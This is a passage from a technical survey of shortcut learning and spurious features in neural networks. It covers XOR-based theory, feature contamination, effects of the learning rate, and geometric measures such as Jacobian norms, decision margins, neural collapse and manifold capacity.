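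For x₁, the product y·x₁ equals −x₂, which averages to zero unless the neuron already responds to x₂. A neuron's response to x₁ can therefore grow only in proportion to its response to x₂, and vice versa. With small random starting weights spread over d inputs, this growth is initially slower than the shortcut's by a factor of about √d.

Training then passes through three phases. The first is very short, about √(log d / d)/η steps. For the network to predict from x₃, each neuron's shortcut weight must have the same sign as its output weight a. About half the neurons start with mismatched signs, and the push on the shortcut weight corrects them.

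In the second phase, which takes about log log d / η steps, the shortcut weights grow exponentially. A larger shortcut weight makes the output weight grow, which in turn makes the shortcut weight grow faster. The XOR weights also grow exponentially, but they start much smaller. By the end of this phase, the network predicts almost entirely from x₃.

The third phase takes up most of the training. Let γ be the typical size of the network's output, which is now on the correct side for the majority and on the wrong side for the minority. Each step changes a shortcut weight w₃ by roughly

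ηw₃(p − σ(γ)), where σ(γ) = 1/(1 + e^(−γ))

is the network's confidence in its answer. The shortcut therefore grows more slowly as this confidence approaches p. The growth of the XOR weights shrinks by a factor of about e^(−γ), because the network already classifies the majority examples confidently and they have little gradient left. The minority examples still have large gradients, but the theorem assumes that they are too rare to compensate.

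The theorem states that after about log d / η steps, accuracy tends to 100% on the majority and to 0% on the minority as d grows. Glasgow had earlier proved that this kind of network can learn XOR in about the same number of steps when there is no shortcut. The theorem requires the minority share, 1 − p, to shrink faster than 1/log d. It also covers only this number of steps, so it doesn't establish whether the network would learn XOR later.

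For a fixed p, the growth formula suggests that it might. The shortcut weights stop growing when σ(γ) = p, so γ settles at γ\* = ln(p/(1 − p)), or 2.20 for p = 0.9. The network then has exactly the confidence that the shortcut justifies on its own. Majority examples push the shortcut weights up as strongly as minority examples push them down, but both groups favour the XOR feature, which can now grow. For a single idealised neuron, a lemma gives the number of steps until the XOR weight overtakes the shortcut weight as

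ln(√γ\* / w₀) / [2ηp(1 − p)γ\*],

where w₀ is the XOR weight when the shortcut settles. With w₀ = 0.01 and η = 0.05, this takes about 250 steps for p = 0.9, 1,200 for p = 0.99 and 8,100 for p = 0.999. A strong correlation can thus delay the core feature for a long time without blocking it.

Nobody has proved this for the full network. In simulations with d = 100 and a large enough minority share, the shortcut weights rose and then fell, and several neurons began to learn XOR around step 500. The neurons separated into two groups, one responding mainly to the shortcut and the other mainly to XOR. The shortcut group never disappeared, although the network eventually classified both majority and minority examples correctly.

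These results bear on four findings from experiments that Qiu, Kuang and Goel published in 2024:

| Finding | Support in the XOR model |
|---|---|
| An easier shortcut slows the core feature | Proved for a linear shortcut and a vanishing minority |
| Learning does not divide cleanly into a shortcut stage and a core stage | Implied by the analysis of the earliest steps |
| The shortcut remains after the network learns the core feature | Observed in simulations |
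| Separate groups of neurons carry the two features | Observed in simulations |

The phases also matter for methods such as *Just Train Twice*, which trains one model briefly, then trains a second with more weight on the examples the first got wrong. If the first model stops training before the shortcut dominates, its mistakes may not identify the minority. If the separate groups of neurons form in real networks, they would help explain why refitting the head can recover core features.

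### Early learning in very wide networks

Fazla and Hashemi prove a result about early learning that applies to any minority share but relies on a more restrictive model. In the limit of infinite width, with suitably scaled weights, a network behaves like a linear model with fixed features. Its training depends on the neural tangent kernel K(x, x′), which measures how much a training step on x′ changes the output at x. Fazla and Hashemi assume the form

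K(x, x′) = β_c yy′ + β_s aa′,

where a = ±1 is now the spurious attribute, and β_c and β_s are the strengths of the core and spurious features.

The average output is zero at the start, so the logistic loss gives every example the same expected pull of ½ towards its label. If the attribute agrees with the label in a share p of the examples, the expected output in the direction of the correct label initially changes at the rate

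- ½[β_c + β_s(2p − 1)] for majority examples
- ½[β_c − β_s(2p − 1)] for minority examples.

When β_s(2p − 1) > β_c, the minority rate is negative, so the expected prediction for minority examples moves towards the wrong label and the loss of that prediction rises above its initial value of ln 2. With p = 0.9, this happens if the spurious feature is more than 1.25 times as strong as the core feature, but it cannot happen with balanced data.

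The proof also assumes that separate sets of weights process the core and spurious features, and that each feature has the same strength in every example, although a second version relaxes the latter assumption. It covers only an initial period of unspecified length. The theorem takes β_c and β_s as given, so it doesn't explain why a background should be stronger than a bird. It is closer to the first gradient step in a linear model than to the XOR result, since the kernel contains the core feature from the start.

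A training example's early loss may therefore depend more on its background than on how hard its core feature is to recognise. Fazla and Hashemi tested this using EL2N, a score that rises with the model's error on an example. On Waterbirds, training on the lowest-scoring tenth of the data gave a worst-group accuracy of 39.9%, compared with 88.1% for the highest-scoring tenth. This fits the theory, because the lowest-scoring tenth should consist mostly of majority examples. But the order was reversed on MetaShift, another image dataset with shifting contexts, where the lowest scores gave 53.5% and the highest 35.2%. A high loss there probably reflects other difficulties besides a misleading context.

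### Feature contamination

Simplicity bias concerns features that predict the label in training. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Contamination*, argue that networks learn label-irrelevant features as well, and that these can cause failures at deployment. In their model, an input is a sum of core and background features:

x = y Σ_core zⱼmⱼ + Σ_background zⱼmⱼ.

The directions mⱼ are at right angles to one another. The feature strengths zⱼ are independent of each other and of the label. All strengths lie between 0 and 1 in training, but the background strengths lie between −1 and 0 at deployment.

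The usual explanations don't apply in this setting, because the core features predict the label perfectly and the background is uncorrelated with the label. The core features and the background also occupy separate directions, unlike the line and the photograph in Nagarajan and colleagues' brightness experiment.

The network again has one layer of ReLU neurons, but its output weights are fixed, some positive and some negative. Training uses fresh examples at each step and a penalty on large weights. The loss is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·f(x)), which is zero once the output has the correct sign and a magnitude of at least 1.

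Take a neuron with a positive output weight, so that its activity favours "cow". If the neuron is active on a cow, a training step moves its weights towards that input, and if it is active on a camel, a step moves them away. For a background feature with average strength μ, the net push is roughly proportional to

μ · [P(active | cow) − P(active | camel)].

At the start, a neuron that favours "cow" is active about equally often on both classes, so their pushes on its background weight cancel. As it learns the core features, it becomes active on nearly all cows and almost no camels. The camels no longer cancel the push from the cows, so the neuron gains weight on the background. The neurons that favour "camel" do the same with the classes exchanged. The push depends on μ, so the assumption that all background strengths are positive in training is important. A background centred on zero would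 receive little push of this kind.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, a constant fraction of neurons develops this asymmetry. The combined background weight in these neurons grows as large as the combined core weight, up to logarithmic factors. The network's risk falls towards zero on the training distribution but remains roughly constant at deployment. In a linear network, every neuron passes on its weighted sum for every example, so the pushes on the background weights keep cancelling and those weights stay near their small random starting values.

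Two neurons are enough to show the effect at deployment. Let s = +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, let b be the strength of the background, and let

f = max(0, s + b) − max(0, −s + b).

When b is between 0 and 1, as in training, the output for a cow is 1 + b and the hinge loss is zero. When b = −0.8, the output drops to 0.2 and the loss rises to 0.8. When b = −1, neither neuron is active and the output is zero. Without the ReLUs, f would equal (s + b) − (−s + b) = 2s, so the background would cancel out.

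In this example, the background weakens the correct answer but never reverses it. The theorem is likewise about the hinge loss rather than the error rate, so a high risk at deployment does not necessarily mean the network misclassifies most inputs.

The evidence from large networks is less direct. Zhang and colleagues began with CLIP, a family of models pretrained on images and captions, whose features work well on many shifted datasets. They trained randomly initialised networks with the same architecture to reproduce CLIP's features, then fitted linear heads on both sets of features.

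The copies were about as accurate as the originals on the training distribution, but less accurate under distribution shift. On shifted versions of ImageNet, they closed only about half of the average gap in robustness between ordinary networks and CLIP, after adjusting for accuracy on the training distribution. They did even worse on iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs, and on DomainNet, which contains images in several styles.

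Zhang and colleagues argue that any spurious correlations in CLIP's features should harm both the originals and the copies, so these correlations cannot explain the difference between them. That is reasonable, but it leaves open explanations other than feature contamination. The copies learned to match CLIP only on the training images, and many functions that match it there could differ from it on other images.

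Other observations fit the proposed mechanism more closely. Neurons in the copies were strongly active for a few classes and nearly inactive for most others, and they distinguished less between classes on shifted images. The researchers also added red pixels, unrelated to the label, around CIFAR-10 photographs. When visualised, the features a ResNet learned from these images differed clearly in colour from those of a network trained on the original photographs. These results make contamination in deep networks plausible, but they don't measure how much it reduces accuracy.

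Distinguishing this problem from spurious correlation matters for choosing a remedy. Balancing the groups does not help here, because the background is already distributed identically in both classes. Restricting weight updates to the core directions would work in the theoretical model, but nobody can reliably find those directions without first knowing the core features. Zhang and colleagues conjecture, with only preliminary evidence, that diverse pretraining helps by representing label-irrelevant features in a form that a linear head can separate from the core ones.

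### The learning rate and the choice between solutions

If reliance on a shortcut depends on how training proceeds, changing the learning rate should change that reliance. Barsbey and colleagues tested this on several datasets and networks. They usually trained with a constant learning rate until the network classified every training example correctly. They then measured accuracy on data in which the shortcut was unrelated to the label, except for CelebA, where they measured worst-group accuracy. The shortcut conflicted with the label in 2.5% of the training images for Colored MNIST and Double MNIST, and in 10% for the digit and photograph pairs.

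| Dataset | Shortcut | Network | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Colour of the digit | Fully connected | 72.7% | 76.1% |
| Colored MNIST | Colour of the digit | ResNet18 | 68.3% | 91.5% |
| Double MNIST | A second, brighter digit | ResNet50 | 42.0% | 95.7% |
| Digit and photograph pairs | The digit | ResNet18 | 26.2% | 47.5% |
| CelebA | Hair colour | Swin Transformer | 40.9% | 48.2% |

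These are the lowest and highest averages across the learning rates tested. Accuracy generally rose with the learning rate, and the researchers stopped increasing it where training diverged or accuracy collapsed. The effect was much larger in the ResNets than in the fully connected network. It was modest in the CelebA experiment, which used real photographs and a pretrained model, and accuracy on the worst group stayed below 50%. The label was gender and the shortcut was hair colour, the reverse of their roles in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments.

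The proposed explanation starts when the network is predicting from the shortcut. Large steps make the weights grow quickly, which scales up all the outputs. If the outputs grow by a factor of k, the loss on a misclassified example grows in proportion to k, while the loss on a correctly classified one shrinks exponentially.

Suppose 2.5% of examples conflict with the shortcut and every output has size 1. The conflicting examples then account for 10% of the logistic loss and 7% of the gradient with respect to the outputs. If every output has size 5, these shares rise to 95% and 79%. Larger outputs therefore increase the weight of the conflicting examples without any change to the loss function.

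In the experiments, accuracy correlated strongly with the largest share of a batch's loss that came from conflicting examples. The correlation supports this explanation but doesn't show that the loss share caused the improvement.

The size of the minority probably explains why this appears to conflict with the XOR theorem, in which confident reliance on the shortcut suppresses the core feature. In the theorem, the minority share vanishes so quickly that its gradients never dominate during the period analysed, whereas Barsbey and colleagues kept it at a few per cent or more. Their explanation agrees better with the XOR simulations that used a larger minority share, in which the shortcut weights grew too large and then shrank.

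The results are unlikely to be due to larger learning rates covering more distance in the same number of steps. Longer training also covers more distance, and in linear models it slowly reduces statistical skew. But when Barsbey and colleagues continued training on Colored MNIST well past perfect training accuracy, test accuracy barely changed at either low or high learning rates. The early steps seem to matter most. On ordinary CIFAR-10, a network that switched from a learning rate of 0.1 to 0.001 after 1,000 steps kept nearly all of the benefit in test accuracy.

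Batch size and momentum also have this effect, although, like the learning rate, neither alters the training objective. Changing only the batch size moved the accuracy of a ResNet18 on Colored MNIST between 68.4% and 90.3%, and changing only the momentum, which carries part of each update over into the next, moved it between 68.4% and 91.2%.

They therefore count against the view that the objective alone determines the bias. According to Barsbey and colleagues, Puli and colleagues argue that maximum-margin classification inevitably exploits spurious features, and suggest that large learning rates help by making the margins more uniform across examples. On Colored MNIST and Double MNIST, however, the gap in average loss between examples that agreed with the shortcut and examples that conflicted with it was larger at the high learning rate than at the low one.

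The experiments have limited bearing on Rajput's theorem about true risk minimisers, because Barsbey and colleagues focus on tasks in which the core features predict the training label perfectly. In such tasks, many networks can reach zero training error, and the optimiser influences which one training finds. Under direct influence, as with the blurred photographs, the true risk minimiser itself uses the background, regardless of the learning rate.

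## How the geometry of a learned classifier is measured

Two networks can fit the same training set perfectly and still differ in how much they rely on a shortcut. Accuracy on data where the shortcut fails will reveal this difference, but such data are often unavailable. Researchers therefore also study a classifier's geometry, meaning how its features respond to changes in the input, where its decision boundary lies, and how it arranges the classes. Measures of these properties can rank the same models in opposite orders.

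### Sensitivity to changes in the input

Suppose a feature extractor φ turns d input numbers into m features. Its Jacobian J(x) is an m × d table of partial derivatives. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which feature i changes as input j changes. For a small change δ,

φ(x + δ) ≈ φ(x) + J(x)δ.

Researchers use the Jacobian in several ways:

- The Frobenius norm ‖J‖_F, the square root of the sum of all squared entries, measures overall sensitivity.
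- For a direction w of length 1, ‖Jw‖ measures sensitivity along that direction alone, for example towards a greener background.
- Representation drift is the mean squared change in the features, D = E‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖², when δ is random noise with variance σ² in each input.

When the noise δ is weak, the drift D and the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian J measure almost the same thing. The noise is independent across input coordinates, so the cross terms in ‖Jδ‖² average to zero and D ≈ σ² E‖J‖_F². Neither number shows which input directions the features respond to.

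Rajput compared the total drift with the drift along a single direction w by dividing E‖J‖_F² by E‖Jw‖². The ratio is 1 if the extractor responds only to w, and d if it responds equally to every direction. He also estimated the main nuisance directions of a small vision transformer (an image network that processes a picture as a sequence of patches) from the gradients of its loss. The strongest direction accounted for 1.5% of the total drift, and the strongest 50 together accounted for 26%. Total drift could therefore fall substantially with little change along any particular spurious direction.

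Even directional sensitivity can mislead, because it is a rate per unit of input. In the earlier example with 90 majority and 10 minority points, the classifier trained on the small core feature has a weight of 2.7 on that feature and 0.58 on the spurious one, so by this measure it is almost five times as sensitive to the core feature. But the core feature ranges only from −0.1 to 0.1, while the spurious feature ranges from −1 to 1. Swapping a cow's shape for a camel's therefore changes the output by 0.54, while swapping the background changes it by 1.16.

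The scale of the features causes a similar problem. Doubling every feature and halving the head's weights leaves all predictions unchanged but quadruples the drift, D. Comparisons between networks must therefore account for the head. If the head's output changes by at most L for each unit of change in the features, its mean squared change is at most L²D. Rajput estimated L during training for two of the methods compared below and found nearly the same value for both.

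Low drift does not guarantee good accuracy either, since an extractor that returned the same features for every input would have no drift. *The Matching Principle* (Rajput, 2026), a companion paper, compared three ways of training a ResNet18 to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. One was virtual adversarial training, which looks for the small input change that most alters the model's output and penalises the resulting change in output, without using the label. Another penalised the model's response to random noise.

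| Training method | Drift in the last stage | Accuracy under the worst of several image changes |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 22.5 | 62.5% |
| Virtual adversarial training | 13.4 | 81.7% |
| Penalty on response to noise | 9.7 | 69.2% |

Both alternatives reduced drift and improved on ERM, but the one with the lowest drift was not the most accurate. Rajput found a clearer conflict between reducing drift and improving accuracy in an experiment on estimating body poses. When part of the image was covered, a noise penalty reduced drift from 0.279 to 0.060, but average accuracy across several levels of covering fell from 43.4% to 35.3%. Each comparison used a single training run per method.

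### The distance and orientation of the decision boundary

Features can move without changing any decision, so some researchers measure the decision boundary directly. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, define the margin of an input x within a set of directions S as the length of the smallest change that stays within S and alters the predicted class:

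margin_S(x) = min ‖δ‖ over all δ in S for which the prediction at x + δ differs from that at x.

For a linear classifier with output f(x) and weights w, the margin along a direction u of length 1 is |f(x)|/|w·u|. It is shortest when u is perpendicular to the boundary and infinite when u is parallel to it. Comparing margins in several directions shows the boundary's orientation as well as its distance. For deep networks, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues use DeepFool, an algorithm that repeatedly treats the boundary as flat and steps towards it. The size of any change it finds that alters the class is an upper limit on the true margin.

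The first test of the method used artificial data with 100 dimensions. One direction separated the two classes, and the other 99 contained only noise. A network with ten hidden layers classified new examples perfectly, and its margins were measured on 1,000 points.

| Directions searched | Median margin |
|---|---|
| The one that separates the classes | 2.5 |
| The other 99 together | 12.4 |
| Three random directions perpendicular to the separating one | 102.0 |
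| Three random directions | 27.9 |

The network had placed its boundary almost entirely across the useful direction. In the last two rows, three random directions overlap slightly with the useful one, which is enough to shorten the margin considerably. A researcher who searches along directions unrelated to the features may therefore see moderate margins everywhere and miss the useful direction.

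Nobody knows the useful directions of real photographs in advance, so Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues divided images by spatial frequency. Low frequencies describe broad shapes and shading, and high frequencies describe fine detail. On MNIST and ImageNet, margins were short at low frequencies and long at high ones. When they trained new networks on images with the low and high frequencies swapped, the pattern of margins largely swapped too, so it came from the data and not just from the networks' design.

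The most direct test used CIFAR-10, where margins were more even across frequencies. A network trained on images with the high frequencies removed had much longer margins in those directions. Training an existing network on the filtered images for a few more epochs could have the same effect. The original boundary therefore depended on high-frequency features in the training data.

Measuring the margin along a direction is useful for studying spurious features when the suspect direction is known. A short margin along the background direction, for example, shows that a modest change of background can alter the decision. But the directions with short margins are those that predicted the label in training, which include both core and spurious features, so the margin cannot show which features will still predict the label when the data changes.

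A margin also has to be compared with how much the feature changes. In the 90/10 example, a new majority photograph has a margin of 0.32 along the core feature and 1.46 along the spurious one, so the boundary is closer in the core direction. But changing the background moves the spurious feature by 2 and crosses the boundary, while changing the animal moves the core feature by only 0.2 and does not.

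Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues conclude that networks are approximately invariant to features that don't predict the label, which seems to contradict the feature contamination found by Zhang and colleagues. Both results can hold for two reasons. First, the noise in the artificial data was centred on zero, while contamination depends on a background with a non-zero average. Second, margins don't measure changes in confidence. In the earlier two-neuron example, the background never reverses a prediction, so the margin along it is infinite even though the output depends heavily on it.

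### Class layout and neural collapse

Class layout describes how examples of the same class cluster in feature space, compared with how far apart the classes are. Rajput measures it with a ratio, here called the layout score:

layout score = (mean distance between two examples of the same class) / (mean distance between two class centres).

A lower score means tighter or better separated classes. The score is a ratio of distances, so multiplying all features by a constant does not change it, which avoids the scaling problem of the Jacobian.

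Papyan, Han and Donoho described an extreme form of class layout in 2020 and called it neural collapse. They continued to train image networks after the training error had reached zero, and observed four tendencies:

- The features of all training examples in a class converge to the class mean.
- The class means become equally far from the overall mean and form equal angles with one another, as wide as possible.
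- The head's weight vector for each class lines up with that class's mean.
- The head increasingly chooses whichever class mean is nearest.

The C class means, measured from the overall mean, add up to zero. If they all have length 1 and the cosine between any two is q, the squared length of their sum is C + C(C − 1)q. Setting this to zero gives q = −1/(C − 1), which is −1 for two classes and −1/9 for ten.

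A common measure of the first tendency is Tr(Σ_W Σ_B⁺)/C. Here Σ_W is the covariance of features within classes, Σ_B is the covariance of the class means, and ⁺ denotes a pseudo-inverse, which inverts a matrix only along the directions where it isn't zero. The measure approaches zero as the features in each class shrink to a single point.

This symmetrical arrangement assumes classes of equal size. In 2021, Fang and colleagues studied a simplified model in which the optimiser can choose the last-layer features freely. They found that when some classes have many more examples than others, the head's weight vectors for the small classes move closer together. In the limit, these vectors point in the same direction, so the head can no longer distinguish between those classes. Their result concerns unequal classes, whereas a spurious correlation usually creates unequal groups within a class.

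Differences between groups may not show in a network's outputs on the training data, so the collapse of each class's training outputs to a single value is not evidence that the network has learned the core feature. In the 90/10 example with the small core feature, the training outputs have collapsed, with every point at exactly 1 on the correct side. On new photographs, the outputs for cows split into two clusters, one on each side of the boundary. The Waterbirds network of Sagawa and colleagues likewise fitted its worst group almost perfectly in training but not on new images.

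Measuring layout on new data helps only if the groups are properly represented. The table shows the layout score for each 90/10 classifier on new photographs, using the classifier's output as a one-number representation.

| Size of core feature | Score with 90% majority examples | Score with balanced groups | Minority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 1.08 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.01 | 100% |

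When the groups are in their training proportions, the first classifier looks well organised even though it gets every minority photograph wrong. In most pairs of cow photographs, both cows stand on grass, so their outputs are identical, and the few cows on sand barely affect the average. Balancing the groups reveals the failure, but it requires labels for the spurious feature, and a researcher with those labels could simply compute worst-group accuracy. The layout score adds information mainly when there is no finished head to test, or when several heads will use the same features.

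### Manifold capacity

The images of one object form a continuous set in feature space as its pose, lighting and background change. Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky, in *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds* (2018), call this set the object's manifold and ask how many manifolds a linear head can separate. Suppose a space of N features contains P manifolds, each with a random label of +1 or −1. When P and N are both large, the manifold capacity is the largest ratio P/N at which a linear head can put every manifold entirely on its correct side.

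Two extreme cases are easy to work out. If each manifold is a single point in a random position, a classical result of Cover puts the capacity at 2. Now let each manifold extend without limit in D random directions. A head that keeps a whole manifold on one side must have weights perpendicular to all D of them. The P manifolds together impose PD such conditions and leave N − PD dimensions in which to separate P points. Cover's result then gives P = 2(N − PD), or

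P/N = 2/(1 + 2D).

Most manifolds lie between these extremes because they have a limited size. Chung and colleagues describe each by an effective radius and an effective dimension, calculated from the points that constrain the separating head. Increasing either reduces the capacity.

If the background varies freely for every animal, each manifold extends along an additional direction. In the formula above, going from one such direction to two lowers the capacity from 0.67 to 0.40. Removing the background from the representation would reverse this drop, so high capacity can be a sign that an extractor has discarded irrelevant variation.

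High manifold capacity can be a sign of a shortcut. If almost every photograph of a cow shows grass, the sampled cow manifold hardly extends along the background direction, and the background helps to separate it from the other manifolds. Capacity computed on such data would be higher for an extractor that keeps the background. Capacity is also limited by its use of random labels, which make it a measure of general separability. A representation could separate most groupings of its manifolds easily and still do badly on the one grouping that matters. The theory also assumes a large number of manifolds, P, so it is of little use for a two-class task unless the classes contain many distinct objects.

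Simpler measures capture only the dimension of the features. *Geometry as a Missing Axis of Representation Quality* (Katende, 2025) uses the participation ratio, (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², where λᵢ is the variance of the features along their i-th principal direction. It equals D when the variance is spread evenly over D directions. Katende added two penalties to the training objective, one on this dimension and one on the sensitivity of the features. On a breast cancer dataset, accuracy rose from 81.6% to 89.8% with 5% of the labels, but fell from 83.3% to 81.0% with only four labelled examples. These experiments did not involve spurious features. A low dimension would not show that spurious features are absent, since a network that predicts from the background alone needs only one dimension.

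### When the Jacobian and the class layout disagree

Rajput trained the small vision transformer mentioned above on CIFAR-10 in five ways. ERM used only the original images. Adversarial training took 20 gradient steps to alter each image so as to increase the loss as much as possible, changing no pixel by more than 4/255 of its range. It trained the network on the altered images.

Noise matching trained the network to classify both the original image and a copy with random noise. It also penalised the squared distance between their features, keeping the penalty below 30% of the classification loss. The "two-view" control used the same pairs of images without the penalty, so comparing the two methods isolates the effect of matching the features. Virtual adversarial training was the fifth method.

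| Training method | Jacobian norm | Layout score | Accuracy of a linear head refitted on the final features |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 34.58 | 1.093 | 68.2% |
| Virtual adversarial training | 5.01 | 1.276 | 78.8% |
| Two-view control | 13.09 | 1.074 | 78.7% |
| Noise matching | 8.08 | 0.904 | 79.6% |
| Adversarial training | 2.99 | 1.353 | 67.3% |

Of the five networks, the one trained adversarially is the most stable by Jacobian norm, where lower means more stable, but the least well organised by layout score. Noise matching has the best layout score but only the third-lowest norm.

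The two-view control accounted for most of the fall in the Jacobian norm between ERM and noise matching, and for almost all of the gain in accuracy. On clean images, ERM reached about 70% accuracy, while the control and noise matching both reached about 80%. Training on noisy copies thus made the network more accurate and less sensitive. The layout score barely changed between ERM and the control, but it dropped from 1.074 to 0.904 when the matching penalty was added, so matching the features tightened the classes.

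Only the result for adversarial training is an average over three runs, and its layout score varied by 0.020 between them. ERM and the control were each run only once, so the gap of 0.019 between them is too small to interpret. Accuracy may also explain some of the differences in layout, since adversarial training produced one of the two least accurate sets of features, and a network that separates classes poorly might be expected to have a poor layout. However, virtual adversarial training was about as accurate as the control and still had a worse layout than ERM, so accuracy can't be the whole explanation.

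A related experiment in *The Matching Principle* used three runs throughout and found the same order. The layout score was 1.11 for ERM, 1.37 for virtual adversarial training, 1.48 for adversarial training and 0.97 for an equal penalty on all input directions. That penalty barely changed clean accuracy (78.4%, against 78.0% for ERM), so its better layout is easier to attribute to the penalty. Adversarial training reduced clean accuracy to 64.7%.

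Rajput explains the disagreement by saying that adversarial training suppresses the response to the directions it attacks, and that the remaining sensitivity concentrates elsewhere. This may be part of the explanation, but the Frobenius norm includes every direction, and it fell to less than a tenth of its value under ERM. The layout score also shows that the distances between classes shrank more than the distances within them.

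The Jacobian norm can fall while the layout score rises. Suppose an extractor outputs two features, (s, 0.5n), where s = ±1 is the class and n is noise with variance 1. Its Jacobian norm is 1.12 and its layout score is 0.28. If training changes the output to (0.1s, 0.1n), the norm falls to 0.14 because both features have shrunk. The layout score doubles to 0.56 because the useful feature has shrunk more than the noise.

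Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues provide independent evidence that adversarial training can affect a network far outside the range of the perturbations used in training. They found that adversarially training an ImageNet network increased its margin most in high-frequency directions, where the margin of the ordinarily trained network was already much larger than those perturbations.

Neither measure predicted robustness in general. In the three-run experiment, the equal penalty gave 73.6% accuracy under random noise, compared with 62.2% for adversarial training and 50.2% for ERM. Under adversarial attack, its accuracy was 20.3%, slightly below ERM's 22.2% and well below adversarial training's 44.6%. CIFAR-10 has no planted spurious feature, so these results show that the measures can disagree, but not which one better tracks reliance on a shortcut.

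The layout scores do not test Rajput's theorem about true risk minimisers. The theorem gives a lower bound on the linear approximation to drift, σ² E‖J‖_F², and Rajput states that the layout score is a separate statistic. A network could satisfy the bound whether its layout is good or bad.

### Which directions a sensitivity penalty covers

If only some input directions will change at deployment, it makes sense to measure and penalise sensitivity in those directions. In *The Matching Principle*, Rajput works out when such a penalty succeeds. Let Δ be the change that deployment makes to an input, and let Σ = E[ΔΔᵀ], a matrix that records how strongly inputs move in each direction. To first order, the resulting drift is E[Tr(J Σ Jᵀ)]. Training adds a penalty of the same form, but with a matrix Σ′ that the designer has to choose:

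classification loss + λ E[Tr(J Σ′ Jᵀ)].

The linear case has an exact solution. Suppose v contains the weights that a model would learn without the penalty, and training minimises ½‖w − v‖² + λwᵀΣ′w. Setting the derivative to zero gives

w = (I + 2λΣ′)⁻¹v, with drift wᵀΣw.

If Σ′ penalises a direction with strength μ, the penalty divides the weight in that direction by 1 + 2λμ, so the weight doesn't change when μ is zero, however large λ is. Rajput's coverage theorem follows from this. A very strong penalty removes all deployment drift, whatever the initial weights, if and only if Σ′ covers every direction in which Σ is non-zero. Otherwise, for some initial weights, the drift stays above a fixed positive value however large λ is.

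The example has two inputs. The vertical input determines the label, and the horizontal input shifts at deployment with variance 1. Both weights start at 1. The table compares penalties of equal total strength.

| Penalised direction | Weights (horizontal, vertical) at λ = 5 | Drift at λ = 5 | Drift as λ grows without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Horizontal | (0.09, 1) | 0.008 | 0 |
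| Both equally | (0.17, 0.17) | 0.028 | 0 |
| Vertical | (1, 0.09) | 1 | 1 |

Penalising the vertical direction is worse than applying no penalty, because it leaves the drift in place and shrinks the useful weight. A penalty can also cover a direction only partly. A penalty along the diagonal would remove the drift for these initial weights, but if the initial weights had been (1, 0), a quarter of the drift would remain at any λ. The theorem therefore requires full coverage, and a good result on one set of initial weights doesn't show that coverage is full.

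Rajput recommends the equal penalty when the deployment directions are unknown, since it covers all of them. The linear argument for this advice has a weakness, because the penalty in the example shrinks both weights by the same factor. The sign of the output doesn't change, so every classification stays the same, and the drift falls only because the whole output is smaller. Evidence that an equal penalty helps must therefore come from experiments on networks, such as the gain under random noise described above.

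The theorem's prediction about missed directions is easier to demonstrate in extreme cases than in ordinary training. Rajput added noise to Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, along 16 known directions. Projecting out those directions raised accuracy under the noise from 39.9% to 75.8%, while projecting out 16 wrong ones raised it only to 44.1%. A penalty of ordinary strength gave 64.6% with the right directions and 61.8% with the wrong ones, compared with 44.0% without a penalty, so most of its benefit depended little on which directions it covered. This is consistent with the theorem, because the floor is a limit that practical penalties may not approach.

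Rajput's analysis covers only part of the problem of spurious features. He assumes that deployment changes the input but not the label, and that the change is independent of the original input. He explicitly excludes shifts in the relation between features and labels, including those studied by Arjovsky and colleagues and by Sagawa and colleagues. For example, when the correlation between animal and background reverses, images of cows shift towards sand backgrounds and images of camels towards grass, so the change depends on the class.

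A penalty on the background direction would still make a model respond less to the background, if someone had identified that direction. Whether this is desirable depends on the deployment distribution. With the blurred photographs, the true risk minimiser is right 90% of the time on the training distribution, and the best predictor that ignores the background is right 80% of the time. The coverage theorem does not determine whether the added stability is worth losing ten percentage points of accuracy on that distribution.

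## How a separately trained extractor moves a model away from the true risk minimiser

In separate training, the head can use only the features the frozen extractor provides. The resulting excess risk has four sources, each with its own remedy.

### Four sources of excess risk

Let z = φ(x) be the frozen features, and let 𝓗 be the class of heads available, for example all linear ones. Between the true risk minimiser f\* and the finished model lie three intermediate predictors:

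- g, the best head of any form on these features
- h₁, the best head in 𝓗
- h₂, the head in 𝓗 that unlimited data would produce under the loss and distribution used for fitting.

The finished model uses ĥ, the head fitted on a finite sample. Writing R(h) for the risk of h(φ(x)) on the training distribution, and adding and subtracting the intermediate risks, gives

R(ĥ) − R(f\*) = [R(g) − R(f\*)] + [R(h₁) − R(g)] + [R(h₂) − R(h₁)] + [R(ĥ) − R(h₂)].

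| Difference | Source | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| R(g) − R(f\*) | Information the extractor discarded | A different extractor |
| R(h₁) − R(g) | Limits of the head's class | A more flexible head, or features arranged differently |
| R(h₂) − R(h₁) | Fitting the head to another loss or distribution | Fitting it to the intended one |
| R(ĥ) − R(h₂) | Finite sample | More data for the head |

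The first three differences cannot be negative, but the last can be, because sampling error may happen to move ĥ closer to h₁ if h₂ minimises the wrong objective. More labelled data for the head helps only with this last term. If the extractor was trained on a small sample, the resulting error is already part of the first two terms.

### The cost of discarded information

Under squared loss, f\*(x) is the conditional mean m(x) = E[y | x]. Since z is a function of x, the best head is g(z) = E[y | z] = E[m(x) | z], which averages m over all inputs that the extractor maps to the same features. For any head h,

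E[(h(z) − m(x))²] = E[(h(z) − g(z))²] + E[Var(m(x) | z)].

The cross term vanishes because, given z, h(z) − g(z) is fixed and m(x) − g(z) averages to zero. The last term is the error from discarded information, which equals the expected variance of E[y | x] given the features. It doesn't contain h, so no choice of head can reduce it. The term before it combines the other three sources.

Researchers who study calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies, use the term "grouping loss" for almost the same quantity. *Calibrating sufficiently* (2021) defines it as the mean squared difference between two conditional probabilities, one given all the information and one given less. *Beyond calibration* (2022) estimates it for neural networks, grouping inputs by the model's final score. The head computes that score from the features, so the score retains no more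 information than they do, and the grouping loss of a finished model is an upper bound on the part of that loss due to the extractor.

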